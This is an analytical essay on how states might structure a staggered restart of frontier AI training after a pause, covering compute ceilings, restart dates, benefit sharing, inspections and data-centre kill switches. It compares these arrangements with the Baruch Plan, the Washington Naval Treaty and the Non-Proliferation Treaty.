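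A waiting state would be more likely to resume training than to go to war. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2007) criticises the theory that commitment problems cause war for not explaining how fighting would solve them. This criticism applies less to resuming training, which directly stops a rival from pulling ahead.

An early starter can avoid the problem by paying the waiting state before it pulls ahead, by limiting how much stronger it becomes, or by leaving the waiting state with something that works without the early starter's cooperation.

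### Ceilings and short head starts

A waiting state's main fear is that the early starter will pull too far ahead to stop. A ceiling on training would limit the lead directly. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, list thresholds that various authors have proposed for regulating training:

- 10^21 operations (Miotti and Wasil)
- 10^23 (Bilge)
- 10^24 (Trager and colleagues)
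- 10^25 (the campaign group PauseAI)

These proposals apply to every country, but a staggered restart could also include a ceiling. The country that started first would train up to the ceiling and then stop until its rival caught up.

In the earlier calculation from Gan's model, two equal countries restarting six months apart were 0.10 apart on his capability index at month 6 and 0.48 apart at month 18. If the agreement held the early starter at 0.10 until its rival caught up, and both kept adding chips, the rival would reach 0.10 at month 10.4. They would then advance together and finish at month 20.4, when the waiting state would have finished anyway. The early starter would have the better model for up to ten months but would no longer finish 2.4 months ahead.

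Under the same equations, shortening the head start from six months to three also reduces the final delay from 2.4 months to 1.1.

A fixed limit on training operations can fail because training becomes more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, the limit would allow 2.6 times as much effective training by month 10.4. Miotti and Wasil propose that governments revise the limit at least once a year, and Heim and Koessler suggest doing so as often as every couple of months. But each revision would reopen negotiations with a stronger early starter. Lowering the limit automatically by about 9% a month would offset the trend without another negotiation.

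A ceiling on capability avoids that problem but depends on tests. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that current evaluations can't certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes to prompts can alter a model's score a lot, which would help a developer make its model look weaker.

Plan A has a ceiling that both countries raise together. It also confines AI-assisted economic growth to special zones that all parties monitor, so that neither economy far outgrows the other. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander imagines the American economy growing by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%. If they started equal, the American economy would be about nine times as large after ten years. Over six months, the gap would be only about 12%, so a short head start probably wouldn't require such zones.

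### A date nobody else has to approve

A waiting state may also fear that its wait will never end. A fixed date would let it resume without its rival's approval. If the date depends on conditions, such as passing a safety test, somebody has to decide whether the state has met them. The early starter would have an incentive to judge strictly, since each failure would extend its lead.

Plan A allows its shared pause to last as long as alignment remains unsolved, which is easier to accept when both countries are waiting.

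A fixed date for the waiting state to resume training still works as an assurance after the early starter becomes stronger, if the waiting state already has the chips, staff and electricity it needs. The assurance is much weaker if the waiting state depends on parts imported from its rival. The early starter could also threaten sanctions or force when the date arrives, and no wording in the agreement could prevent that.

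In a common pause, a fixed restart date also limits the damage from cheating. Gan measures a country's exposure to a secret programme as the time the country needs to detect and answer the programme or the time left in the pause, whichever is shorter. In his example, a follower that starts secretly at month 24 needs 5.7 months to catch up, so it has enough time if the common restart is twelve months away but not if the restart is five months away.

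However, the date may arrive while training is still too dangerous. One compromise would be to keep the date unless both countries agreed to postpone it. The early starter would have to stop training during any postponement, so it would gain nothing by inventing a safety problem.

### Sharing the gains

Plan A offers other countries data centres on their territory, access to the new AI systems and a share of the wealth they create. In return, these countries follow rules they have no real vote on. Alexander calls the offer "a nice gesture" and thinks it isn't strictly necessary, because no country besides the United States and China can do much with AI. Countries offered these benefits only as a gesture might doubt that they would last.

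Benefits differ a lot in how easily the early starter could withdraw them:

| Benefit | When the waiting state gets it | Could the early starter withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Before the restart | No, unless it can disable them remotely |
| A copy of the new model | During the head start | No |
| Use of the model on the early starter's servers | During the head start | Yes, at once |
| A share of revenue | Mostly afterwards | Yes |
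| A place in a joint project | Throughout | Partly, since departing staff keep what they have learned |

Chips delivered beforehand pass the test best, but they are an expensive way to compensate a state nearly equal to its rival. In Gan's model, once it resumed training, the waiting state would need 67% more computing power than the early starter to finish at the same time. With 10% more, it would finish 1.9 months late, compared with 2.4 months without the extra computing power.

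A joint project would let the waiting state's researchers take part from the start. Bilge proposes a Joint AI Safety Laboratory for models trained with more than 10^23 operations, and Miotti and Wasil propose a Multinational AGI Consortium for those above 10^24. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would give an international laboratory any model whose risk exceeds a tolerable level. The host country could still expel foreign staff, so partners would want copies of the models stored elsewhere. They would also have to agree on who directs the work.

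Smaller states could develop AI together instead of waiting for the leading states to share theirs. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that Europe and other "bridge powers" could probably pool enough computing power to produce frontier models within a few years. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, though many who have left those countries may not want to return. Keeping up with the frontier would probably require much more investment, but a credible project of their own would give these states a better bargaining position.

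An early starter that shares a model could give away most of its head start, because the waiting state could distil any model it can use. By the earlier estimate, a state that learned freely from an early starter might lose only 0.8 to 1.6 months from a six-month wait. An early starter that wants a lasting lead would therefore refuse to share, but this leakage is useful if its aim is to keep the waiting state in the agreement. It could limit the leakage by sharing its previous model, or by offering finished services in medicine and cyber defence.

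Sharing could also spread dangerous capabilities to developers who haven't done the safety work, which is a good reason to share safety research first.

### Inspectors and open research

A waiting state can't see whether a rival that has resumed training is respecting a ceiling. It may also overestimate the rival's progress, as the United States did with Soviet missiles. Inspectors in the rival's laboratories would help with both problems.

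Plan A goes further and proposes "total research transparency". According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, frontier training centres would publish their designs, training methods and alignment techniques, while centres that serve customers would stay private. Under this standard, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence, everyone could see roughly what any AI researcher can see and run any experiment that researcher can run. Model weights would remain inaccessible, even to the researchers.

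A blog post by someone who works at METR explains why questionnaires aren't enough. For a report on the risks at four AI companies, METR had to justify each question in advance by linking it to a particular danger. Company lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact anything. A friend of the writer compared this to inspecting a building's security without seeing the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

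Openness only partly commits the early starter, which can still expel inspectors. But expelling them would itself be a warning, and the early starter can't take back what they have already learned.

More information may not make a waiting state more patient. Powell distinguishes conflicts caused by uncertainty from those that occur because neither side can make a binding commitment. Britain grew more willing to fight in 1939 as it became surer of Hitler's aims. If inspectors found that the early starter was advancing faster than expected, the waiting state might break the agreement sooner.

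Gan cites Coe and Vaynman (2020) for one reason why states seldom agree to limit their weapons: a country open enough to prove that it is complying may also make itself less secure. An inspector who can confirm that a data centre is following the rules may also learn how to attack it.

Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring. In his common-pause example, each country gains 1.5 from cooperating and has to spend 1.20 of that on monitoring at month 12. A security cost above 0.30 would exceed the remaining gain, so cooperation would end at about month 12 instead of month 18.9.

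The two governments would also find openness hard for different reasons. Friedman thinks China's system is poorly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of military work, while the United States has less power to direct its companies. The METR author accepts that total transparency would expose very valuable company secrets and erase much of the United States' lead.

Narrower inspections would expose fewer secrets, but they would also make it easier to miss a problem that nobody thought to ask about. Inspectors who only check whether a run exceeded a ceiling don't need to read the training code, and the jointly trusted data centre described earlier could check the records for them. The METR author expects to end up with outside audits and would like many more assessors working inside companies.

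### Safety research on both sides

The first state to resume training could keep every promise, and its training could still harm the waiting state. Gan proposes that both countries also commit to the same amount of safety research and let inspectors verify it.

In Gan's common-pause example, the follower normally learns about safety at half the leader's rate. If the follower instead matches the leader's rate, the simulated chance of catastrophe in a 36-month pause falls from 2.3% to 1.6%, a cut of about 32%. Gan applies the same cut to the 10% risk in his payoff formula, lowering it to 6.8%. This raises the value of complying from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating is still worth 3.2 if nobody responds, because the commitment ends when either country breaks the agreement.

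This lowers the chance of discovery needed to deter cheating from 32% to 27% and raises the most each country will pay for monitoring from 1.5 to 1.6. Together, these changes shorten the response window the countries need from 6.9 months to 5.4. The follower's catch-up time shrinks as chips accumulate, but it doesn't fall below 5.4 months until month 25.5, so cooperation lasts until then instead of ending at month 18.9.

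Each further percentage-point reduction in the risk adds about two months. Inspecting the safety work would raise the cost of monitoring, but the commitment would still extend cooperation as long as the increase was less than 27%. Like Gan's other payoffs, the 10% is illustrative.

Sharing safety research matters as well as doing it. Gan simulates a leader that pauses for a year while its follower races, after which both develop AI to the final level. In his severe scenario, this ends in catastrophe 94% of the time. That falls to 62% if the follower learns about safety at the leader's normal rate, and to 47% if it instead adopts half of the leader's safety progress on top of its own. Both are still terrible odds, but much better than 94%.

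A commitment to publish safety findings would survive a change in the balance of power better than most assurances, because published findings can't be taken back. But it is hard to decide what counts as safety research. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, so an early starter could withhold it as a commercial secret. Inspectors can also count the chips assigned to safety work more easily than they can judge its quality.

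### Switches and data centres abroad

The most drastic assurance would let a waiting state stop its rival's machines. Plan A includes this because chips keep accumulating while software progress is paused. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates the effect of this buildup from the AI Futures Project's estimates. Total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes runaway AI progress five times as fast, a process that would have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

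Plan A's remedy is to make the new computing power easy to destroy. The United States would build nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips would need regular encrypted permission from China to keep running. China would build in Canada, and the United States would send the permissions. If one country broke the agreement, the other could withhold permission and destroy the buildings without attacking its rival's territory. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly favour sites away from cities in their scheme for deterrence through sabotage.

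In principle, this passes the commitment test, because the waiting state doesn't have to ask its stronger rival for anything. Forethought doubts it would work in practice. Detecting a breach could take days, by which time the offender might have copied its model elsewhere, disabled the switches or sent troops to defend the site. The injured country might also decide not to act. The fear of retaliation that restrains countries under nuclear deterrence would here stop a country from enforcing the agreement, since its rival would destroy its data centres in return.

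China would have a further reason to hesitate. In Plan A, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power in 2040 and China has 20%. Both also keep their pre-agreement chips in storage, and the United States has ten times as many of these as China. If China triggered the destruction, its computing power would fall from a little over half of the United States' to a tenth.

The switches could also create new dangers in a crisis. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic of the AI Futures Project points out that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes before either country uses a switch, and asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". In one episode, a Chinese company makes a breakthrough that American regulators consider dangerous, and the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until they agree.

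Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but experts would probably disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. A country could also use its switch for unrelated reasons, for instance because its own economy depended less on AI chips.

A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. He argued that research transparency and mutual vulnerability would be a large improvement even if governments had to settle disputes case by case. His argument may hold for a race already out of control, but it is less persuasive for two countries deciding whether a six-month head start is worth the trouble.

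Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the destruction of chips and data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more believable and a false alarm much worse. Forethought also suggests halting construction of chips and data centres and letting software improve slowly instead, so there is less to destroy. But software leaks more easily than hardware, and Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer.

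Plan A's switches would cover too few chips if the head start were short. If a country's chip stock grew at the rate in Epoch AI's sales figures, only 37% of its chips would be new after six months. Turning those off would slow its research by about 20% under Gan's square-root rule. A useful switch would have to cover the chips the early starter already had. It could halt them without destroying them, which would make a mistake far less harmful.

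### A package for a six-month head start

Suppose countries A and B have equally good models and equal computing power, and A restarts six months before B. They might agree to these terms:

| Term | B's fear | Does it still work once A is stronger? |
|---|---|---|
| A stops at 0.10 on Gan's index until B reaches it | A pulls away | Only if A complies, but A's lead is small while it does |
| B restarts at month 6 without further consent | The wait never ends | Yes, if B controls its own chips |
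| A delivers extra chips before it restarts | B gets nothing for waiting | Yes |
| B's cyber defenders may use A's new model before its release | A's model exposes weaknesses in B's networks | No, A can end access |
| Inspectors from third countries work in A's training centres | A breaks the ceiling secretly | Partly, since A can expel them |
| Both countries do and publish the same amount of safety research | A's training causes a disaster | Mostly, since published results remain available |
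| B can halt A's large training clusters while an agreed panel examines a complaint | A ignores the inspectors | Only until A finds a way round the switch |

If A keeps to the ceiling, B catches up by month 10.4 and loses nothing in the later race. On Gan's illustrative payoffs, that race is then worth 1.0 to B, compared with 0.76 if A breaks the ceiling and B's expected share of control falls to 40%.

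If there is a 70% chance that A complies, the package is worth 0.93 to B, before counting the chips. B would be no worse off than if it had raced immediately, as long as the safety research lowered the danger of the later race from 40% to 37.5%. If a secret breach left B with only a 20% share, the danger would have to fall to about 32%.

Country A may find the package unattractive because it would give up its lasting lead, pay for chips and let its rival interrupt its training in return for ten months with a slightly better model. Two nearly equal countries would probably restart together unless they had a particular reason not to, such as one passing the agreed safety tests first.

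Some of B's fears also remain. Researchers in A could spend the months at the ceiling working out what to do when it lifts, and inspectors couldn't measure that progress. A's intelligence agencies could use the permitted model for hacking, outside the training centres that inspectors visit. If they gained hidden access to B's power grid in month 3, they could still have it after B caught up.

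## Earlier treaties that asked some states to accept less

In 1922 Japan agreed to keep a smaller battle fleet than its main rivals. In 1946 the United States asked the Soviet Union to renounce the atomic bomb, which only America had built. Since 1970 most countries have promised to forgo nuclear weapons, while five may keep theirs. In each case one side had to accept being behind and rely on the other's promises, though none involved a staggered restart.

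### The Baruch Plan

American officials knew that their nuclear monopoly would end. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed wartime science, thought in 1944 that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. A State Department paper urged action before other countries had bombs.

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium. Under the plan in his speech (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), countries would first agree on a system of control, put it into operation and establish punishments that no Security Council veto could block. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after these steps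 were complete.

Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium resources, abandon its own bomb and give up its veto over punishment for violations while the United States still had nuclear weapons. In return, the American nuclear monopoly would eventually have ended and the Soviet Union would have gained a share in civilian nuclear technology. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) call the early survey of Soviet resources a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States could have learned what it wanted and abandoned the process before giving up much.

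The group whose study Baruch adapted, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, understood this advantage. Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* contains the group's assurance that if the scheme broke down during the transition, the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". The group recognised that the order of steps might decide whether other countries accepted the plan, but left that order to the negotiators.

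Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the opposite sequence. Under his treaty, countries would ban atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. The veto would stay. Committees would study control and the exchange of information, but the United States would have had to disarm before anyone could check that Soviet work had stopped.

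In private, American officials were less committed to disarming than the public believed. According to the State Department's *Notes of a Meeting* (1946), Admiral Turner reminded Baruch's team in August that the United States had made no definite commitment to destroy its bombs. General Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the stages would take at least five years. General Kenney suggested that a UN military committee certify that the conditions for disposal had been met, which would preserve an American veto over that decision.

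Even if the stages had begun at the start of 1947, under Groves's minimum the United States would have kept its bombs until 1952, more than two years after the first Soviet test. Stalin couldn't have known how soon that test would come, but building a bomb ended the monopoly sooner than waiting for the Americans to give it up would have.

A few officials looked for ways to reassure Moscow. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace (1946), in *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence*, asked President Truman to consider how continued bomb production looked from abroad and recommended a treaty with "a definite sequence of events". In October Richard Tolman, Baruch's scientific adviser, examined whether the United States should stop making bombs during the talks. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Immediate Cessation of Bomb Manufacture” (1946)*, summarises Tolman's objections that Moscow could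 claim production was continuing in secret or that the Americans already had a large stockpile, and that resuming production later would damage relations. The stockpile was in fact tiny, and Wellerstein adds that the United States had no assembled bombs through 1947. It might therefore have given up little by halting production, but it had no way to prove that it had done so.

The Soviet position shifted in the autumn. A Soviet scientific adviser warned that Moscow appeared to oppose verification altogether, and in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* cautions that his approval doesn't show that he wanted or expected an agreement. In August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb.

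On 30 December the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper story in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council. The Department of Energy's *International Control* calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947. It never took effect, so no state ever complied with it or violated it. The United States and the Soviet Union continued their weapons programmes throughout the talks.

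A different order of steps probably wouldn't have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think several causes were each enough to defeat it, including growing mistrust and conflicting interests around the world. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. But the dispute over the order of steps gave each government a respectable reason to refuse the other's terms.

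### The Washington Naval Treaty

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships and battlecruisers, then the main measure of naval power. The treaty eventually allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3.

Japan's naval staff had wanted 70% of the American tonnage instead of 60%. Japanese planners assumed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would have to be about one and a half times as large as the defending fleet. By that rule, the American fleet would be just too small to win if Japan had 70%, at 1.43 times the size of Japan's fleet, but large enough if Japan had 60%, at 1.67 times.

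Article XIX of the treaty made the lower figure easier to accept. It froze fortifications and naval bases in many Pacific territories, including Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong on one side and several of Japan's outlying islands on the other. An American fleet would therefore have to fight near Japan without a strong base west of Hawaii. Japan also avoided a building race that it was likely to lose. The navy was taking close to a third of the national budget, and Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, who led the delegation, didn't believe that Japan could outbuild the United States. (American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's cables and knew that it would settle for 60%.)

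Japan broadly kept to the limits on capital ships for almost fifteen years, but other limits held less well. Finke notes that several parties violated the treaty, some only in spirit and some outright. Japan, for example, built cruisers well over the 10,000 tons the treaty allowed. Foreign observers could easily count the cruisers but couldn't measure their tonnage.

On 29 December 1934 Japan gave two years' notice, which ended the treaty for everyone at the end of 1936. Finke points out that a party did not have to give a reason for leaving. Japan's reasons were partly domestic. Since 1922 its navy had been divided between officers who accepted the limits and officers who found them humiliating. In 1930 the government overrode the naval staff to sign a second treaty, which extended the limits to smaller warships. A nationalist shot the prime minister that November, and naval officers murdered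 another prime minister in 1932. By 1934 a new navy minister had forced out many of the officers who supported the treaties, and the treaties' supporters no longer controlled the navy.

Japan also had more reason to expect a confrontation with the United States after occupying Manchuria in 1931 and announcing its withdrawal from the League of Nations in 1933. The American navy had been below its treaty limits for years, but in March 1934 Congress authorised building up to them, and Japan faced the full disadvantage it had agreed to. Japan then demanded the same upper limit for all the main naval powers, which the United States and Britain refused.

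The commitment problem in the previous section concerned a stronger state that later breaks its promises. In the naval case, the weaker state changed its mind, even though its rivals had largely kept their promises.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970. It allows the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 to keep their weapons: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Finke describes it as unprecedented for a voluntary agreement to give an international body this much control.

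The treaty offers two things in return. Article IV recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits members to share equipment, materials and knowledge where they can. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and towards nuclear disarmament, but specifies no deadline, number of warheads or penalty.

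Although the treaty's terms are openly unequal, nearly every state is a member, 190 by Finke's count, and only North Korea has used the withdrawal clause. This record doesn't prove that the promised compensation kept members in. Many could never have built a bomb, and several that could have, such as West Germany and Japan, had American protection.

The main complaint is about Article VI. The world's nuclear arsenals fell from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to around 12,000, so the nuclear states can claim some progress. But they are still far from disarmament, and New START, which limited American and Russian strategic weapons, has expired. In protest, many states without nuclear weapons backed the 2017 treaty that bans them. None of its 95 signatories possesses nuclear weapons.

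Article IV has delivered more, but the civilian technology it promises can also bring a country closer to a bomb. Iraq and Libya both ran secret weapons programmes while they were members of the treaty. The compensation has also become less exclusive, because in 2008 the main nuclear suppliers exempted India from their trade restrictions although it had never joined. India gained access to much of what members had received for renouncing weapons.

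India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India objected to the permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states, and all three had hostile neighbours. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in 1993, reversed its decision before the notice period ended, and left in 2003, citing American hostility and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Many members don't recognise the withdrawal. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

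The treaty originally had a term of 25 years. When its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, the non-nuclear states gave up their best source of pressure, which was the threat to let the treaty lapse if the nuclear powers ignored Article VI. Since then, a dissatisfied member has had to withdraw on its own and accept the consequences.

### Visible compensation and permanent inequality

| What the weaker side would get | When it was due | Could the weaker side check it? | How long it had to accept less |
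|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan: an end to the American monopoly | After the control system worked | Only if inspectors could rule out hidden bombs | Until the final stage, with no date |
| Washington: a freeze on Pacific bases | At once | Yes, largely by ordinary observation | Until at least the end of 1936 |
| NPT: civilian nuclear technology | Throughout the treaty | Yes, when the help arrived | 25 years, then indefinitely |
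| NPT: nuclear disarmament | No date | Partly | 25 years, then indefinitely |

The two treaties that took effect gave the weaker side a benefit it could see early on. The Baruch Plan offered its main benefit last, and the NPT's undated promise of disarmament has caused the most lasting resentment. These cases support delivering chips or other benefits before an early starter resumes training. But a visible benefit isn't enough to keep a state in an agreement. Japan left even though it could see that Guam remained weakly defended.

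Permanent disadvantage has been less of an obstacle than one might expect. Japan left a treaty that gave it a legal way out after fifteen years, while nearly all the NPT's non-nuclear members have accepted an inferior position with no end date. What each state thought it could achieve alone may matter more. The Soviet Union was already building a bomb in 1946, and Japan's new naval leaders believed in 1934 that they could do better without limits. Most NPT members had no such prospect. In Gan's payoffs, too, distant followers need little in return for waiting, while close rivals demand a lot.

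China's position in AI is much closer to Japan's or the Soviet Union's than to that of a typical NPT member, so the NPT's durability is better evidence about middle powers than about whether China would accept an American head start. Three hand-picked cases can't settle that question, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that one large shock could have changed the outcome in 1946.

### Why AI is harder to limit than battleships

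Battleships took years to build, so negotiators had time that they wouldn't have with AI. Japan laid down the *Yamato*, at almost twice the treaty's maximum tonnage, in November 1937 and commissioned it in December 1941, seven years after giving notice that it would leave the treaty. Japan worked hard to conceal the ship's size, but the United States and Britain could still respond long before it was ready. A country leaving an AI agreement could begin training at once on chips it already had.

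A ratio of battleships also meant roughly the same thing from one year to the next. Suppose an AI treaty allowed one country three chips for every five of its rival's. If the computing power needed for a given capability kept falling threefold each year, the country with fewer chips could match its rival's training with methods about five and a half months more advanced. That gap is within the range of estimates for America's current lead, so better software could cancel a 5:3 ratio without anyone adding a chip, and even a perfect count of chips would not detect the change.

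Tolman's problem would also be worse for AI. The United States couldn't prove in 1946 that it had no hidden bombs, but making a bomb at least required uranium or plutonium from enormous factories. A country could copy a trained model onto ordinary storage in an afternoon, then publicly delete the original and keep the copy.

Zaidi and Dafoe list further differences. Governments ran early nuclear programmes, whereas private companies develop most AI. Additional nuclear weapons also add less strategic value once a country can reliably retaliate after an attack. AI has no obvious point of that kind, so a state with a good model may still fear a rival's better one.

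A short wait could also be easier to keep to. The Japanese officers who hated the naval limits needed more than a decade to gain control of policy. If rivals had a six-month head start, opponents of waiting would have only six months to do the same, though they would have much longer if the head start followed a pause that lasted years.
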